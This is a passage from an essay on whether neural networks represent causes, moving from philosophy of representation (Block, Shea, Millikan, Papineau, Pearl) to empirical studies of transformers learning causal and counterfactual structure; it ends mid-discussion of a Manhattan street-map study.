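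Block's argument is about intelligence, but it also applies to causes. The grill controller with 800 stored rows is a small machine of the kind Block described. Whoever filled in the rows had to know how the flame depends on the gas, but once the rows were filled in, no part of the controller had to represent that dependence.

Functionalists usually reply by pointing to the size of the table. In a model with 50 yes-or-no variables, each variable can be left alone, forced on or forced off, which gives 3⁵⁰ combinations, or about 7 × 10²³. A table needs at least one row for each combination, while 50 equations can cover them all. Any physical system that gets so many answers right must be working most of them out. Whoever writes the table must also foresee every question. If circumstances change in a way that nobody listed, the table has no row for the change, while a system that works out its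 answers can often reuse whatever has stayed the same.

Block anticipated the objection that the lookup table would be too large to exist. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a machine need only be conceivable to count against such a claim. Someone examining an actual network has less reason to worry about a table that couldn't fit in the universe. But a functionalist who gives this reply is now treating wide competence as evidence of how a system works inside, which is different from saying that competence is all there is. Real networks also memorise some of their training data, and a lookup table may be a fair description of them in those cases.

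Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives a more practical reason to care about a system's internal workings. Several algorithms can usually produce the same outputs, and which one a system uses affects how it goes wrong. Suppose each grill controller develops one fault. If the first loses the igniter from its flame equation, it will predict cooked meat in many cases where nobody pressed the igniter. It will still be right when someone sets the flame directly, because those predictions don't use the broken equation. One bad row in the other controller's table gives one wrong answer. A functionalist can add these error patterns to the list of things the controllers do, but a list that includes the effects of internal damage comes close to describing the internal workings.

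None of this yet shows that the inner parts have content of their own. Egan also accepts that the parts are real, but takes a pragmatic view of their content. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call that combination uneasy.

### Correspondence that the system exploits

A map represents a country partly because distances on the paper match distances on the ground. Shea defines a structural correspondence as a mapping f from internal states v to things in the world, such that a relation V holds between two states exactly when a relation H holds between the things they map to:

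V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

This condition is far too easy to satisfy. One can pair off any set of states with any equally large set of things, then define V as whatever relation makes the formula true. Shea remarks that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded to the towns and rivers of India before anyone surveyed India.

Shea therefore adds two conditions for a correspondence to be exploitable. The system's later processing must be systematically sensitive to V, and H must matter to the tasks the system performs. To give the states content, the correspondence must also help explain how the system came to perform those tasks or how it performs them reliably. The alarm calls of vervet monkeys offer a correspondence that fails the first condition. The monkeys have different calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, and one can define a relation among the calls that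 matches how high off the ground each predator usually is. But a monkey that hears the eagle call doesn't compare it with the others, so the calls represent the predators but not their relative heights.

The rat's hippocampus passes this test. It contains place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to activate one another. When a rat is about to set off for food, these cells fire in sequences that match routes it could take. Shea supposes, on current evidence, that the rat compares these sequences and takes the route with the shortest one. If so, it uses the connections between cells as a stand-in for distances between places.

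Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, turn "exploits" into a causal claim that an experimenter could in principle test. Using Woodward's account of causation, they propose that a system exploits a similarity if changing the degree of similarity would change how well the system does. If someone distorted the connections between a rat's place cells, the rat should get worse at finding food, and more distortion should make it worse still. (The relation holds only up to a point, since a map with too much detail is costly to use.)

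One could object that the map's causal effects all come from its structure and none from its similarity to the maze, because an experimenter can change that similarity only by changing the map or the maze. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski answer that the map's structure explains what the rat does but not whether it succeeds. The same change to the map could help the rat in one maze and hurt it in another. If the experimenter rebuilt the maze to fit the changed map, the rat would take different turns and find the food as often as before.

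They use the same idea to separate maps from detectors, which some philosophers think are the same. A thermostat's metal strip bends further as the room gets warmer, so similar shapes correspond to similar temperatures. If the strip were altered so that its shape at 33° was closer to its shape at 17° than to its shape at 34°, the thermostat would work just as well, as long as each shape still occurred at the right temperature and switched the furnace correctly. The thermostat therefore doesn't use the correspondence. Artiga (2026) calls it "structuralism" to hold that exploiting a correspondence makes structural representations both different in kind from detectors and paradigm cases of representation.

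Shea extends the account to causal structure, though with weaker evidence. In experiments by Quentin Huys and colleagues, people moved among six boxes by pressing left or right, and each press won or lost money. They never saw the layout and had to learn it by trying. Their choices suggested that they evaluated sequences of moves in advance but stopped considering any that began with a large loss. Starting from one box, for example, they tended to miss a route that lost 70 pence at first but ended 50 pence ahead. Shea suggests that the brain state for each box might trigger the states for the boxes reachable from it, so that the order of brain states mirrors which situation leads to which. Researchers know little about these brain states, and Shea offers this only as a way a brain could represent causal structure.

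The table-based grill controller fails this test because it uses no relation among its rows. The other controller is a harder case, because Shea holds that a step in a computation does not by itself represent the relation that makes the step useful. A circuit that multiplies the flame by whether the meat is on relies on the dependence of cooking on the flame, and might be said to represent that dependence implicitly. But no state of the circuit stands for the dependence in a form that other processes could use. A controller that stores its equations as data and searches through them to plan a meal does have such states. If Shea is right, a network could compute effects from causes without error and still have no explicit representation that one causes the other.

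This view has to explain how a wrong model differs from a correct model of something else. A distorted map of the rat's maze is a perfect map of some other possible maze, so the map's structure doesn't determine which maze it represents. *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models* (Egan 2018) makes a similar objection, that similarity is symmetric and representation isn't, so a similarity theory needs to add something like use. Shea's account does add to similarity. On his account, the cells represent particular places because they fire in those places and the rat uses them there, and distance is the relation that matters because of the rat's past success in finding food.

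The hospital network shows why this help is necessary. Suppose one internal state stands for taking the drug, another for surviving, and the link between them adds 42 percentage points to the chance of survival. That matches the gap between treated and untreated patients in the records, 74% against 32%. It doesn't match the effect of treating everyone instead of no one, which lowers survival by 15 points. The structure is the same whether it represents the gap in the records or the effect of treatment, so the account has to look at how the network came to have it.

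### Content from selection or training

In teleological theories, what an internal state means depends on its history. As Egan summarizes them, a state means *cat* if and only if it has the natural function of indicating cats. Its function is what earlier states of its kind did that explains why the mechanism still exists. A state can have this function and still be mistaken, just as a heart that fails to pump still has the function of pumping.

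Ruth Millikan, who developed the first full theory of this sort in 1984, ties a state's content to whatever uses the state. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Most slaps may be false alarms, but diving has helped beavers survive because there was sometimes danger, so a slap means danger. Neander instead ties content to the mechanism that produces the state, so that a sensory state represents whatever the mechanism has the function of responding to. Shea notes that Neander also gives resemblance a supplementary role in some cases.

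Millikan's and Neander's theories can disagree about whether a brain state is mistaken. When the toad in Neander's example snaps at a strip of cardboard, its brain state is mistaken on Millikan's theory, because toads that snapped in the past benefited from getting food. Although the toad gets no food, its sensory state is accurate on Neander's theory, because the cardboard is long, thin and moving lengthwise. A theory can't determine when a state is mistaken unless it determines what the state is about. Egan thinks disagreements like the one about the toad are a serious problem for teleological theories, because she sees no fact about function that settles them.

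The theories agree about the hospital network. Its training rewarded predictions of past records, so 0.74 is a true claim about the treated patients in those records, and the hospital is mistaken to use the network to prescribe. Shea's theory, which counts learning from feedback as a source of functions, leads to the same conclusion. The link between the two states never corresponded to the drug's effect, so such a correspondence can't explain any success the network has had.

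This seems right about the network but doesn't explain how anything could represent a cause wrongly. If only successful correspondences give a state its content, a false belief about a drug would always be a true belief about something else. The natural answer is that the success can belong to a whole class of states. Suppose a network learns from randomised trials of hundreds of drugs, and its links guide treatment well because they match the drugs' effects. If noise in one small trial then leads it to give a harmful drug a positive link, that link is wrong about the drug's effect, because links of this kind have represented effects. So a system can probably be mistaken about a particular cause only if it has been right about others.

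Historical theories have odd consequences too, since they allow identical networks to represent different things. Suppose doctors gave out a drug without regard to how ill anyone was, so that the survival rate in the records equals the rate to expect if everybody were treated. One network learns from the records, another learns by choosing treatments and seeing who survives, and by coincidence they end up with identical weights. On a historical theory, the first can represent the rate in the records and the second the effect of the drug. If doctors later start giving the drug mainly to dying patients, the first network's number will be out of date while the second's will still be correct, although neither network has changed.

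On the functional account, the two networks count as the same for as long as the hospital uses them in the same way. That verdict seems better to a patient deciding whether to trust them, but the historical one seems better to an engineer trying to explain why the first network's predictions got worse. On the historical account, a network whose weights came from a random number generator and happened to match a trained network's would represent nothing at first, however well it performed, because it would have no history of success. I don't think many engineers would accept that, though on Shea's view the network could presumably soon acquire content by learning from feedback.

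### What makes a causal model true

Even if we agree that an arrow in a model is meant causally, we must still be able to say what in the world would make it correct. In *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, Papineau (2025) complains that most work on causal models takes the direction of the arrows for granted, and he tries to explain that direction.

His example has weight W and anxiety A, which are independent of each other and both raise blood pressure H. Each e below is a noise term that covers all the other influences on a variable:

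- W = e_W
- A = e_A
- H = aW + bA + e_H

As plain algebra, these equations have no direction. We can start from H and write W = H/a + e*_W and A = H/b + e*_A, with new noise terms chosen to keep all the values the same. The rewritten equations fit every possible observation equally well but suggest that blood pressure causes weight and anxiety. The new noise term for weight is e*_W = −(b/a)e_A − e_H/a, and the new one for H is e*_H = ae_W + be_A + e_H. Both contain e_A and e_H, so if the original noise terms were independent, the new ones are not. Papineau proposes that X causes Y if and only if X comes before Y in a system of deterministic laws, ordered like these equations, whose noise terms are independent.

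If someone models survival in the hospital example as a function of the drug plus noise, the noise includes whether the patient is naturally resistant to the disease. Resistance also affects who gets the drug, because doctors prescribe it mainly for hypertension, which only resistant patients have. The noise terms for survival and for receiving the drug are therefore correlated, so on this view the equation is false as a causal claim, however well it fits the records.

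Independent noise can't be quite enough, though. Let Y = X + U, where X and U are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. Then X = ½Y + V, where V = ½(X − U), and V is independent of Y. So the equations pass the test whether X or Y is treated as the cause. Papineau grants that some systems of equations pass but get the real causal order wrong. He would exclude some because they aren't genuine laws, and others because they stop working when more variables are added.

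Adding variables doesn't help in this example if all the noise follows bell curves, because one can always keep the wrong order by adding an arrow whose influence exactly cancels another's. Papineau can't dismiss such arrows merely because they cancel, since he relies on a case of exact cancelling himself. In his example, contraceptive pills can cause blood clots directly, but they also reduce the risk by preventing pregnancies, which cause clots too. If the two effects balanced exactly, women on the pill would get clots no more often than other women. Whether he can dismiss the added arrows therefore depends largely on his account of what counts as a law.

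Papineau also uses the pill case against Woodward, because giving women the pill would leave the overall rate of clots unchanged. Woodward answers by distinguishing a total cause from a contributing cause, whose effect appears when one holds other variables fixed. Papineau reports a long dispute over whether this works. The functional account can give the same answer, because its complete description covers every intervention, including giving the pill to women who would not have become pregnant anyway, which would reveal the pill's direct effect on clots.

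In *The Metaphysics of Causal Models* (2008), Toby Handfield, Charles Twardy, Kevin Korb and Graham Oppy propose a more physical requirement, that each arrow correspond to a possible causal process, such as a moving object that carries energy from one place to another. They remove an arrow if other events make its process physically impossible. Once Suzy's rock has shattered the bottle, Billy's rock can no longer shatter it, so they remove the arrow from Billy's throw. The proposal suits rocks and gas flames better than absences, because when meat stays raw for lack of gas, no process runs from the missing gas to the meat.

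Both proposals give conditions for a causal model to be true, but neither explains what makes a state inside a network a causal claim. The hospital's equation is false as a causal claim but good as a summary of the records, and Papineau's theory doesn't determine whether the network's 0.74 is a causal claim or a summary. A complete account of a network's causal errors would have to combine a theory of truth like his with a theory of content based on structure, history or use.

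### What researchers mean by a network's "representations"

Suppose researchers find that they can read from the hospital network's internal activity whether a patient is naturally resistant, although the records never mention resistance. Whether the network represents resistance depends partly on what "represents" means. In *What are representations for?* (2022), the philosopher of neuroscience Rosa Cao distinguishes four senses of "representation". It can mean a person's conscious thought, a pattern of activity that varies with something of interest, anything that does a certain job such as carrying information for a user, or a general scheme for encoding a class of contents in physical form. Cao asks the audience to work out which sense the word has at each point in a single passage from a neuroscience textbook.

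The researchers have found a pattern that varies with resistance, but it may not function as a representation of resistance, because the rest of the network might not use it. A pragmatist about representation might ask for a way to identify the same pattern reliably, and for evidence that changing it alters the network's behaviour as one would expect if it stood for resistance. Researchers have developed formal tests along these lines. If changing the pattern from "resistant" to "not resistant" lowers the predicted chance of survival, that is good evidence that the network uses it.

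A structuralist would still ask whether the network uses relations between this pattern and others. If the pattern only lowers one number, it resembles the thermostat's strip more than the rat's map. Someone who ties content to history would ask why training produced the pattern, and might find that it was useful as a sign of hypertension, which the records do contain. The test alone can't show whether the pattern represents "resistant" or "has hypertension, and so is probably resistant", since changing the pattern would lower the prediction either way. Patients with only one of the conditions could help, but in this hospital only resistant patients have hypertension, and the 5% of resistant patients who lack it look like any other patient until the outcome is known.

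### A computer made of dominoes

Even a perfect causal model might leave out why something happens. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, take an example from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after falling. To test whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in an input row and tips the first. The falling dominoes run through loops that check for divisors. A signal then travels down a "divisor stretch" if the loops detect a divisor, or down a "prime stretch" if they don't.

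A certain domino in the divisor stretch never falls. A model that tracks every domino can be used to trace this to its neighbours not falling, then to their neighbours not falling, and so on back to the start. Gupta and Pruthi argue that this misses the explanation, which is that 641 is prime. The example poses a difficulty for everyone discussed so far, because the model predicts the effect of pushing any domino and its structure matches the machine's exactly.

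The obvious response is to add a variable for whether the input is prime, which Gupta and Pruthi summarise as "world models can capture understanding if we put understanding into the states". They reply that if states can be as abstract as we like, no failure could count against the idea that world models amount to understanding. A reviewer found this reply circular, since it makes world models inadequate by defining them narrowly, and asked why a concept of primality should make the idea untestable. Gupta and Pruthi answered that unlimited abstraction makes the notion of a world model too vague to refute, so they keep to the level of description used in earlier research.

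I think the reviewer has the stronger argument, because abstraction doesn't have to be unlimited. A model of dominoes already ignores the molecules, and Papineau argues that causation itself appears only when we describe physical systems coarsely. An abstract variable belongs in a model if it helps the model make correct predictions that could have turned out wrong. A model of the machine could have variables for the number of dominoes in the input row, whether the machine has found a divisor, and which stretch falls. It would correctly predict that adding one domino to a row of 641 sends the signal down the divisor stretch, because 642 is even. It would also predict that knocking over the first domino of the divisor stretch by hand makes the machine give the wrong verdict on 641.

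One could test whether a network has such a variable by showing it a second domino computer with a completely different layout. A network that only tracks dominoes would have to follow the whole cascade again, while one that represents primality and what the machine is for could predict the result without doing so.

The example does show a limit on what causal models explain. The fact that 641 is prime isn't a cause that an intervention could alter, because changing the number of dominoes leaves 641 prime. Explaining why it is prime takes arithmetic, and more detail about the dominoes wouldn't help.

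Gupta and Pruthi's example of Niels Bohr's atomic model is harder to accommodate. Bohr proposed that electrons jump between fixed orbits to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies. Following Karl Popper, Gupta and Pruthi say that someone who can picture the jumps but doesn't know what problem they solved hasn't understood the theory. One can add the light to the model as an effect of the jumps, but the fact that Bohr was trying to explain it belongs to the history of physics. A network could lack that fact and still represent everything that, on Bohr's theory, causes the light.

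## Can a network trained only to predict learn a causal model?

The hospital network learned from records in which doctors had chosen the treatments, and those records don't show what would happen if everybody took the drug. According to Judea Pearl, all learning by prediction has this problem. His *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) argued that nearly all machine learning worked in a purely statistical mode, and that such a system could not predict the effects of an intervention it had never encountered, such as a ban on cigarettes.

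The argument starts from the ladder of causation, on which answering a question on one rung requires information from that rung or a higher one. A learning system tunes its parameters on observations, which belong to the lowest rung, so it can answer only questions on that rung. Pearl considered the reply that deep learning is more than curve-fitting because it also guards against overfitting, or matching the accidents of a particular sample. He answered that a system is still on the bottom rung if it optimises some property of the observed data, "however noble or sophisticated", without reference to the world outside the data.

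### What the hierarchy theorem rules out

The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues supports this argument mathematically. They first define what it would mean for one rung to collapse into a lower one, by comparing a system's true structural causal model with every other model that has the same observed variables. The second rung collapses into the first if every model that matches the true one on all associations also matches it on the effects of all interventions. Any model that fitted the observations would then give the right effects. The third rung collapses into the second if every model that matches the true one on all interventions also matches it on all counterfactuals.

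The theorem states that the models with any such collapse form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has probability 0 of having one. A collapse between the upper two rungs is still possible. For example, if Y always equals X, as with a switch that never fails, experiments also determine the counterfactuals. No model has a collapse between the lower two rungs.

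In the hospital example, we can build a second model by substituting the true model's equations for hypertension and for the doctor's choice into its equation for survival, so that only background terms remain on the right-hand side. The new model generates exactly the same records, so studying them for longer could not tell the two models apart. But the drug does nothing in the new model, where 44% of patients survive whether or not they take it. In the true model, only 25% survive if everybody takes it.

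A lack of correlation is also an unreliable guide to causation. Suppose half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated ones. The drug may be useless, but the same data also fit a model constructed by Bareinboim and colleagues in which a quarter of patients would recover only with the drug, a quarter would never recover, and half would recover either way. In this model, the doctors give the drug to all the patients who would never recover, to none of those it would help, and to half of the rest. Treating everybody would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

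The theorem is about what can be determined from data, which is a weaker conclusion than Pearl's. A network trained on the hospital's records could still end up representing the drug's true effect, but the records alone would give no basis for choosing that model over its rivals. The choice would have to come from something else, such as a built-in preference for certain kinds of model. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result for causal inference, since much of the field consists of conditions under which lower-rung data and some modest assumptions give higher-rung answers. One common assumption is that variables are independent only when the causal structure makes them so, not because several influences happen to cancel. That assumption would rule out the strange prescribing pattern just described, and it often allows researchers to recover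 part of a causal graph from observations.

The theorem also takes the rung of the data as given. Pearl's argument depends on the further claim that all data a system receives passively come from the bottom rung, which the theorem doesn't prove.

### Parrots and text about experiments

Language models cast doubt on that further claim, because they learn by predicting text yet sometimes answered causal questions well. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation in which the models still didn't understand causes. An ordinary causal model of smoking has variables for smoking and cancer. They defined a "meta" causal model as one whose variables encode causal facts about other models, such as the fact that smoking causes cancer. People write such facts down, so the facts become correlated with one another in text, and a language model can learn "smoking causes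 cancer" the same way it learns the capital of France. The researchers conjectured that this explained language models' successes at causal inference, and took their tests to show that the models of the time were weak even at repeating causal facts.

When Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, asked Pearl whether AI programs were still on the first rung, he conceded that the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text", and text may contain information from the upper rungs. Pearl had tried ChatGPT on a story about a firing squad, in which a captain signals and two soldiers shoot a prisoner. With some prompting, it answered that the prisoner would still have died if the first soldier had not fired, because the second would have shot him. But Pearl denied that ChatGPT had a causal model. He predicted that it "won't generalize" and would need prompting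 again from scratch on a problem about inoculations with the same causal structure.

This objection is better than the original argument because an experiment can test it. A system that only recites answers should fail on causal structures whose answers nobody has written out.

Current models do quite well on problems of that kind. The CLadder benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions about small causal structures, some of them contrary to common sense, and the questions take some calculation. On newly generated CLadder questions, *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports an overall accuracy of 55.5% for GPT-3.5-turbo, little better than guessing, and 81.4% for GPT-5.5. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test of causal reasoning in agents that do data science, GPT-6 had a pass rate of 96% against 81% for GPT-5.5 in one comparison, and 90% against 69% in another.

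Open-ended counterfactuals are harder. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asks models to trace the long-run consequences of a changed premise. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11. The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, which tend to have more stable mechanisms. *METER* (2026) asks causal questions about a given context. People got 91% of its counterfactual questions right, compared with about 73% for the reasoning model Qwen3-Next-Thinking, though the strongest models have improved since.

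Such scores are hard to explain as recitation of stored facts. A model might have learned the formulas of causal inference from textbooks and applied them to new numbers, but we usually call that reasoning when a student does it. Nor does a wrong answer prove that the network lacks the information needed for a right one. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), language models answered CLadder questions in which the evidence contradicts common sense. Their yes-or-no answers defaulted to common sense and were right only about half the time. But about 97% of the time, a probe, a simple function trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity, recovered the answer that the evidence supported.

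In all these tests, outsiders also can't be sure what a commercial model could have memorised, because its training text is enormous and mostly secret. A cleaner test would use a network trained only on text the experimenters had written themselves.

### A network trained on 59,049 causal models

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) ran such a test in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*. They start from the point Pearl conceded, that data can reach a learner passively without being observational. In their example, from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Alice drinks from a bottle and shrinks, then reasons that she will get into the garden whether the cake makes her larger or smaller. Somebody who only reads the book still learns about an intervention, its result, and Alice's reasoning about another intervention. Similarly, if the hospital's files included the report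 of a randomised trial, a network that learned to predict its words would be learning from second-rung data.

Their artificial world contains every causal model of the following form with four variables:

Vⱼ = Uⱼ + wⱼⱼ + Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ⱼ₎ wᵢⱼVᵢ

Each variable is the sum of a constant, the weighted values of earlier variables, and a little random noise. A model has four constants and six possible arrows between variables. Each constant and each arrow's weight is −1, 0 or 1, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 models. Butkus and Kriegeskorte described the models in lines of an invented language. Every line begins with a marker for its type, data or inference, and a four-letter code for one model. A data line then lists up to two interventions and the resulting noisy values of the variables. An inference line instead lists one or two observations and up to two interventions, followed by the correct counterfactual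 answer, given as a mean and a standard deviation for each variable.

They trained a 12-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol. Training ran for 300 rounds of about 1.2 million lines each. For 1,000 randomly chosen causal models, the training text included data lines but no inference lines. The main question was whether the network could still answer counterfactual questions about these models.

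The network generalised to the 1,000 held-out models, for which it had seen no inference lines. Its predicted means for them were off by 0.016 on average, against 2.237 for a baseline that always gives the average answer. On models for which it had seen inference lines, the error was 0.017. Because the network writes numbers to one decimal place, most of its answers must have been right to the last digit. These figures come from the version of the work presented at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference. The abstract of Butkus and Kriegeskorte's NeurIPS paper reports the same generalisation without figures. In a thread about that paper, Butkus (2025) gives about 59,000 models, with 1,000 held out.

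The network can't have memorised these answers, because they were never in its training text. The four-letter code doesn't help by itself either, because it is arbitrary. The network had to work out each held-out model's weights from the data lines, then use a method for counterfactuals that it had learned on other models. Pearl had said that ChatGPT could not apply a solution to a new problem in this way.

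Butkus and Kriegeskorte also trained linear probes to read each weight from the network's activity just after the code, where guessing would be right a third of the time. By the sixth layer, a probe could read the constant for V₁ almost perfectly. Accuracy reached 76% for the weight on the arrow from V₁ to V₂ and never rose above 50% for the constant for V₄. Since the network's answers were nearly perfect, it must either hold the remaining information in a form that a linear probe can't read or compute it later in the line.

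They then edited the activity. In one example, the arrow from V₁ to V₂ had weight 0, and they adjusted the activity in the third layer until the probe read the weight as 1. The network's answers to a counterfactual question changed to those the altered equations imply. This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because it shows that the network uses what the probe reads. It is also close to what Gładziejewski and Miłkowski ask for, since changing the internal structure changed the answers as the correspondence predicts. Editing the third layer worked surprisingly well, given that the probe there read this weight correctly for only 40% of the models it was tested on. Butkus refers readers to the NeurIPS paper for more quantitative results on the edits.

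These results are consistent with the hierarchy theorem because the training text in effect supplied the assumptions that are necessary under the theorem. The data lines described interventions and used different symbols for setting a variable and for observing one. The other 58,049 models came with worked counterfactuals, so the network had many third-rung examples from which to learn the method. For a held-out model, the data lines would not determine the counterfactuals if any structural causal model were possible. But the training text included only linear models with independent added noise, and for those models, experiments determine the weights, which determine the counterfactuals.

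The setting also made the task easier in three ways. Arrows always run from a lower-numbered variable to a higher-numbered one, so the network never has to infer which of two variables is the cause. No latent variable affects two others. Each line also names its model, so the network can combine the roughly 3,000 data lines about the same mechanism. A language model trained on newspapers has no such labels, so it has to infer which sentences describe the same mechanism, and some of those sentences will be false.

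Butkus and Kriegeskorte call their setting a toy and leave open whether the result extends to real language models. But Pearl originally claimed that systems trained this way cannot get beyond association, and one counterexample, even in a toy setting, is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible.

### Counterfactuals worked out from the prompt

The supplied code is the easiest of these limits to remove. In the experiments of Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, the network has to learn the mechanism from examples in its prompt. Each prompt lists pairs of values generated by y = βx + u, with a β that differs from prompt to prompt. It then points to one of the pairs, (x_z, y_z), and gives a new value x′. The network has to predict what y would have been in that case if x had been x′:

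y′ = y_z + β(x′ − x_z)

This is Pearl's rule for linear models again, except that the network has to estimate β from all the pairs. It also has to find the right pair and carry over that pair's noise.

A transformer modelled on GPT-2 came close to the best possible accuracy once the prompt contained enough examples. Three kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence one step at a time, also learned the task but needed more examples. Miller and colleagues then tested which parts of the transformer were needed. Networks without attention, which copies information from one position in a sequence to another, did no better than always guessing the average, however many examples they got. Networks with attention and no other processing layers still learned the task, though less accurately. Eight attention heads (separate copying units) did better stacked one per layer than side by side in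 a single layer, which makes sense if the network has to pass intermediate results along. More varied training data also reduced the error, even on prompts drawn from a different distribution.

They then tested a harder problem, in which predator and prey populations affect each other over time. The network is given one noisy history and has to produce the whole history that would have followed from a different starting point. A simple recurrent network had the lowest error and the transformer the highest, though the differences were within the margin of error.

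They also prove a lemma that explains why the task is possible. If the equation is known, and each combination of x and y could have come from only one value of the noise, then a counterfactual can be calculated from the observed values. This condition holds when the noise is added or multiplied, for example. But the lemma doesn't determine which equation to use. The inert drug and the outcome-reversing drug, which no trial can tell apart, both meet the condition, since under either equation a patient's outcome reveals the value of the noise.

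Miller and colleagues trained their network on prompts that each ended with the true counterfactual answer, and it learned by reducing its error on those answers. Their experiments show that a transformer can learn Pearl's three steps of abduction, action and prediction when its training data includes correct answers. They are weaker evidence that a network can learn these steps from ordinary text. People write plenty of counterfactual claims, but nobody can observe whether a patient who died would have lived with a different treatment, so the text can't contain checked answers. Miller and colleagues also assume that there are no latent common causes, which they say is difficult to satisfy in the real world.

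### Causal graphs read off a forecaster

Some researchers make the bolder claim that a network may not need descriptions of interventions, because a good forecaster already contains the causal graph of whatever it forecasts. Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, derive a causal interpretation of attention. They propose using a trained GPT model to recover the causal structure behind a sequence without further training, and test the idea on Othello and chess. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) gives conditions under which a transformer trained to forecast identifies the causal structure. Math and Lienhart (2026), in *Your autoregressive model already reveals the causal graph*, prove that reducing the standard prediction loss also reduces an upper bound on the error in identifying causes. On data that included diagnostic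 logs from vehicles, their method beat the strongest alternative by more than 20 points on F1, a score that penalises both missed and spurious causal links.

The hierarchy theorem allows this, because sequences are ordered in time and these methods add assumptions. Economists say that one series *Granger-causes* another if its past helps to predict the other better than the other's own past does alone. Since causes come before their effects, the time order rules out causation from later events to earlier ones. If nothing relevant is hidden, Granger causes can be real causes. Otherwise they may not be. A falling barometer helps to predict a storm, but pushing the needle down won't cause one. *Models with a Cause* similarly proves that existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model from ordered text if the text satisfies the standard causal assumptions. Whether a trained network adds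 anything to the assumptions and the time order remains to be shown.

For one popular way of reading a graph from a network, the answer seems to be no. Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, began with what looked like a discovery. They trained Mamba, a recent alternative to the transformer, to predict the next step of several series at once. One matrix of weights, W_in, carries the series into the network and another, W_out, carries the predictions out. They multiplied the two,

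S = |W_out W_in|

and read each entry as the strength of the arrow from one series to another. On simulated data, the strong entries matched the true arrows. Adding data from interventions seemed to help this method more than it helped ordinary regression, with p < 10⁻⁵ in all 12 settings. They then subjected the result to five controls.

The first control replaced Mamba with a purely linear network of the same capacity, which did as well or better on every dataset. The measure is the chance that a true arrow gets a higher score than a false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a small chaotic system with three variables, Mamba scored 0.52 and the linear network 0.94. The second control was Lasso, a form of linear regression from the 1990s that sets weak coefficients to zero. The network recovered the graph better than the best simple regression in only 6 of 48 comparisons, and predicted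 better in none.

The third control used standard benchmarks and real data. On Lorenz-96, a set of weather-like equations whose true graph is known, classical causal methods scored about 0.98 and the Mamba readout scored 0.72. On climate records the readout came near the top, but Lade and colleagues gave this result little weight. Their first answer key included arrows in both directions between El Niño and the Southern Oscillation Index, which are one physical signal with opposite signs. Removing those two arrows left only three, and it moved the Mamba readout from fourth of six methods to first and the Granger test from first to last.

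The last two controls dealt with interventions. The runs with interventional data had also used more data, which alone accounted for about 60% of their apparent advantage. Using 20 random seeds instead of 5 had not exposed this problem, because repeating a confounded experiment only makes its estimate more precise. In the original code, an intervention gave a variable a new random value at every step. When Lade and colleagues instead held the variable constant, as in do(X = c), the network's lead over Lasso shrank to 0.002 and was significant in only 3 of the 12 settings.

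That change of method is less damaging than Lade and colleagues suggest. Randomising a variable also cuts it off from its usual causes, as a clinical trial does, and a forecaster has little chance to learn what a variable affects if it stays constant. The fifth control is more convincing. It restored the random interventions and equalised the amount of data. The classical Granger test then gained up to 0.095 from the interventions, while the network gained at most 0.054. Since a simple statistical test gained more, the network's gain is not evidence that it contains a causal model. Lade and colleagues think some methods cope better than others with the stretches of data that the random values disrupted.

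Their experiments tested one readout, taken from the weights of time-series forecasters, so they don't refute methods that use attention or a network's predicted probabilities, such as those of Rohekar and colleagues and of Math and Lienhart. But they give good reason to check, for any such method, whether a linear model or a classical causal test would have found the same graph from the same data.

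Training for prediction can also lead a network away from the mechanism of interest. *The Predictive-Causal Gap* (2026) considers an encoder that summarises a system and its surroundings in a single number and is trained to predict that number one step ahead. If the surroundings are easier to predict than the system, the best summary is mostly about the surroundings. A more flexible encoder doesn't solve this, because it can only get better at the same objective. In experiments with small neural networks, the system accounted for 49% of the summary's sensitivity on average, and the surroundings for the rest. The result applies most directly to world models that predict their own latent states, as LeCun's do, because training partly determines what they predict. A language model has to predict whatever word comes next, including words that report an experiment's result.

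## Accurate predictions from wrong causal structure

A network can predict almost perfectly and still have the wrong causal structure. City streets are a convenient test case because a street map is a simple causal model for a driver. It gives the result of every possible turn at every intersection. If a network learns from taxi routes to give directions, researchers can compare the map it implies with the real one. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for Manhattan.

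### Good directions without a coherent map

The training data consisted of generated routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, on a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each example gave the two endpoints and then the turns as compass directions. Three transformers were trained to predict the next turn, one on shortest routes, one on shortest routes after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and one on random walks.

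All of the networks succeeded by the usual standards. Nearly 100% of the next turns they predicted were legal. For pairs of endpoints that were not in the training data, 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible. A probe could also read the current intersection from a network's activity more than 90% of the time.

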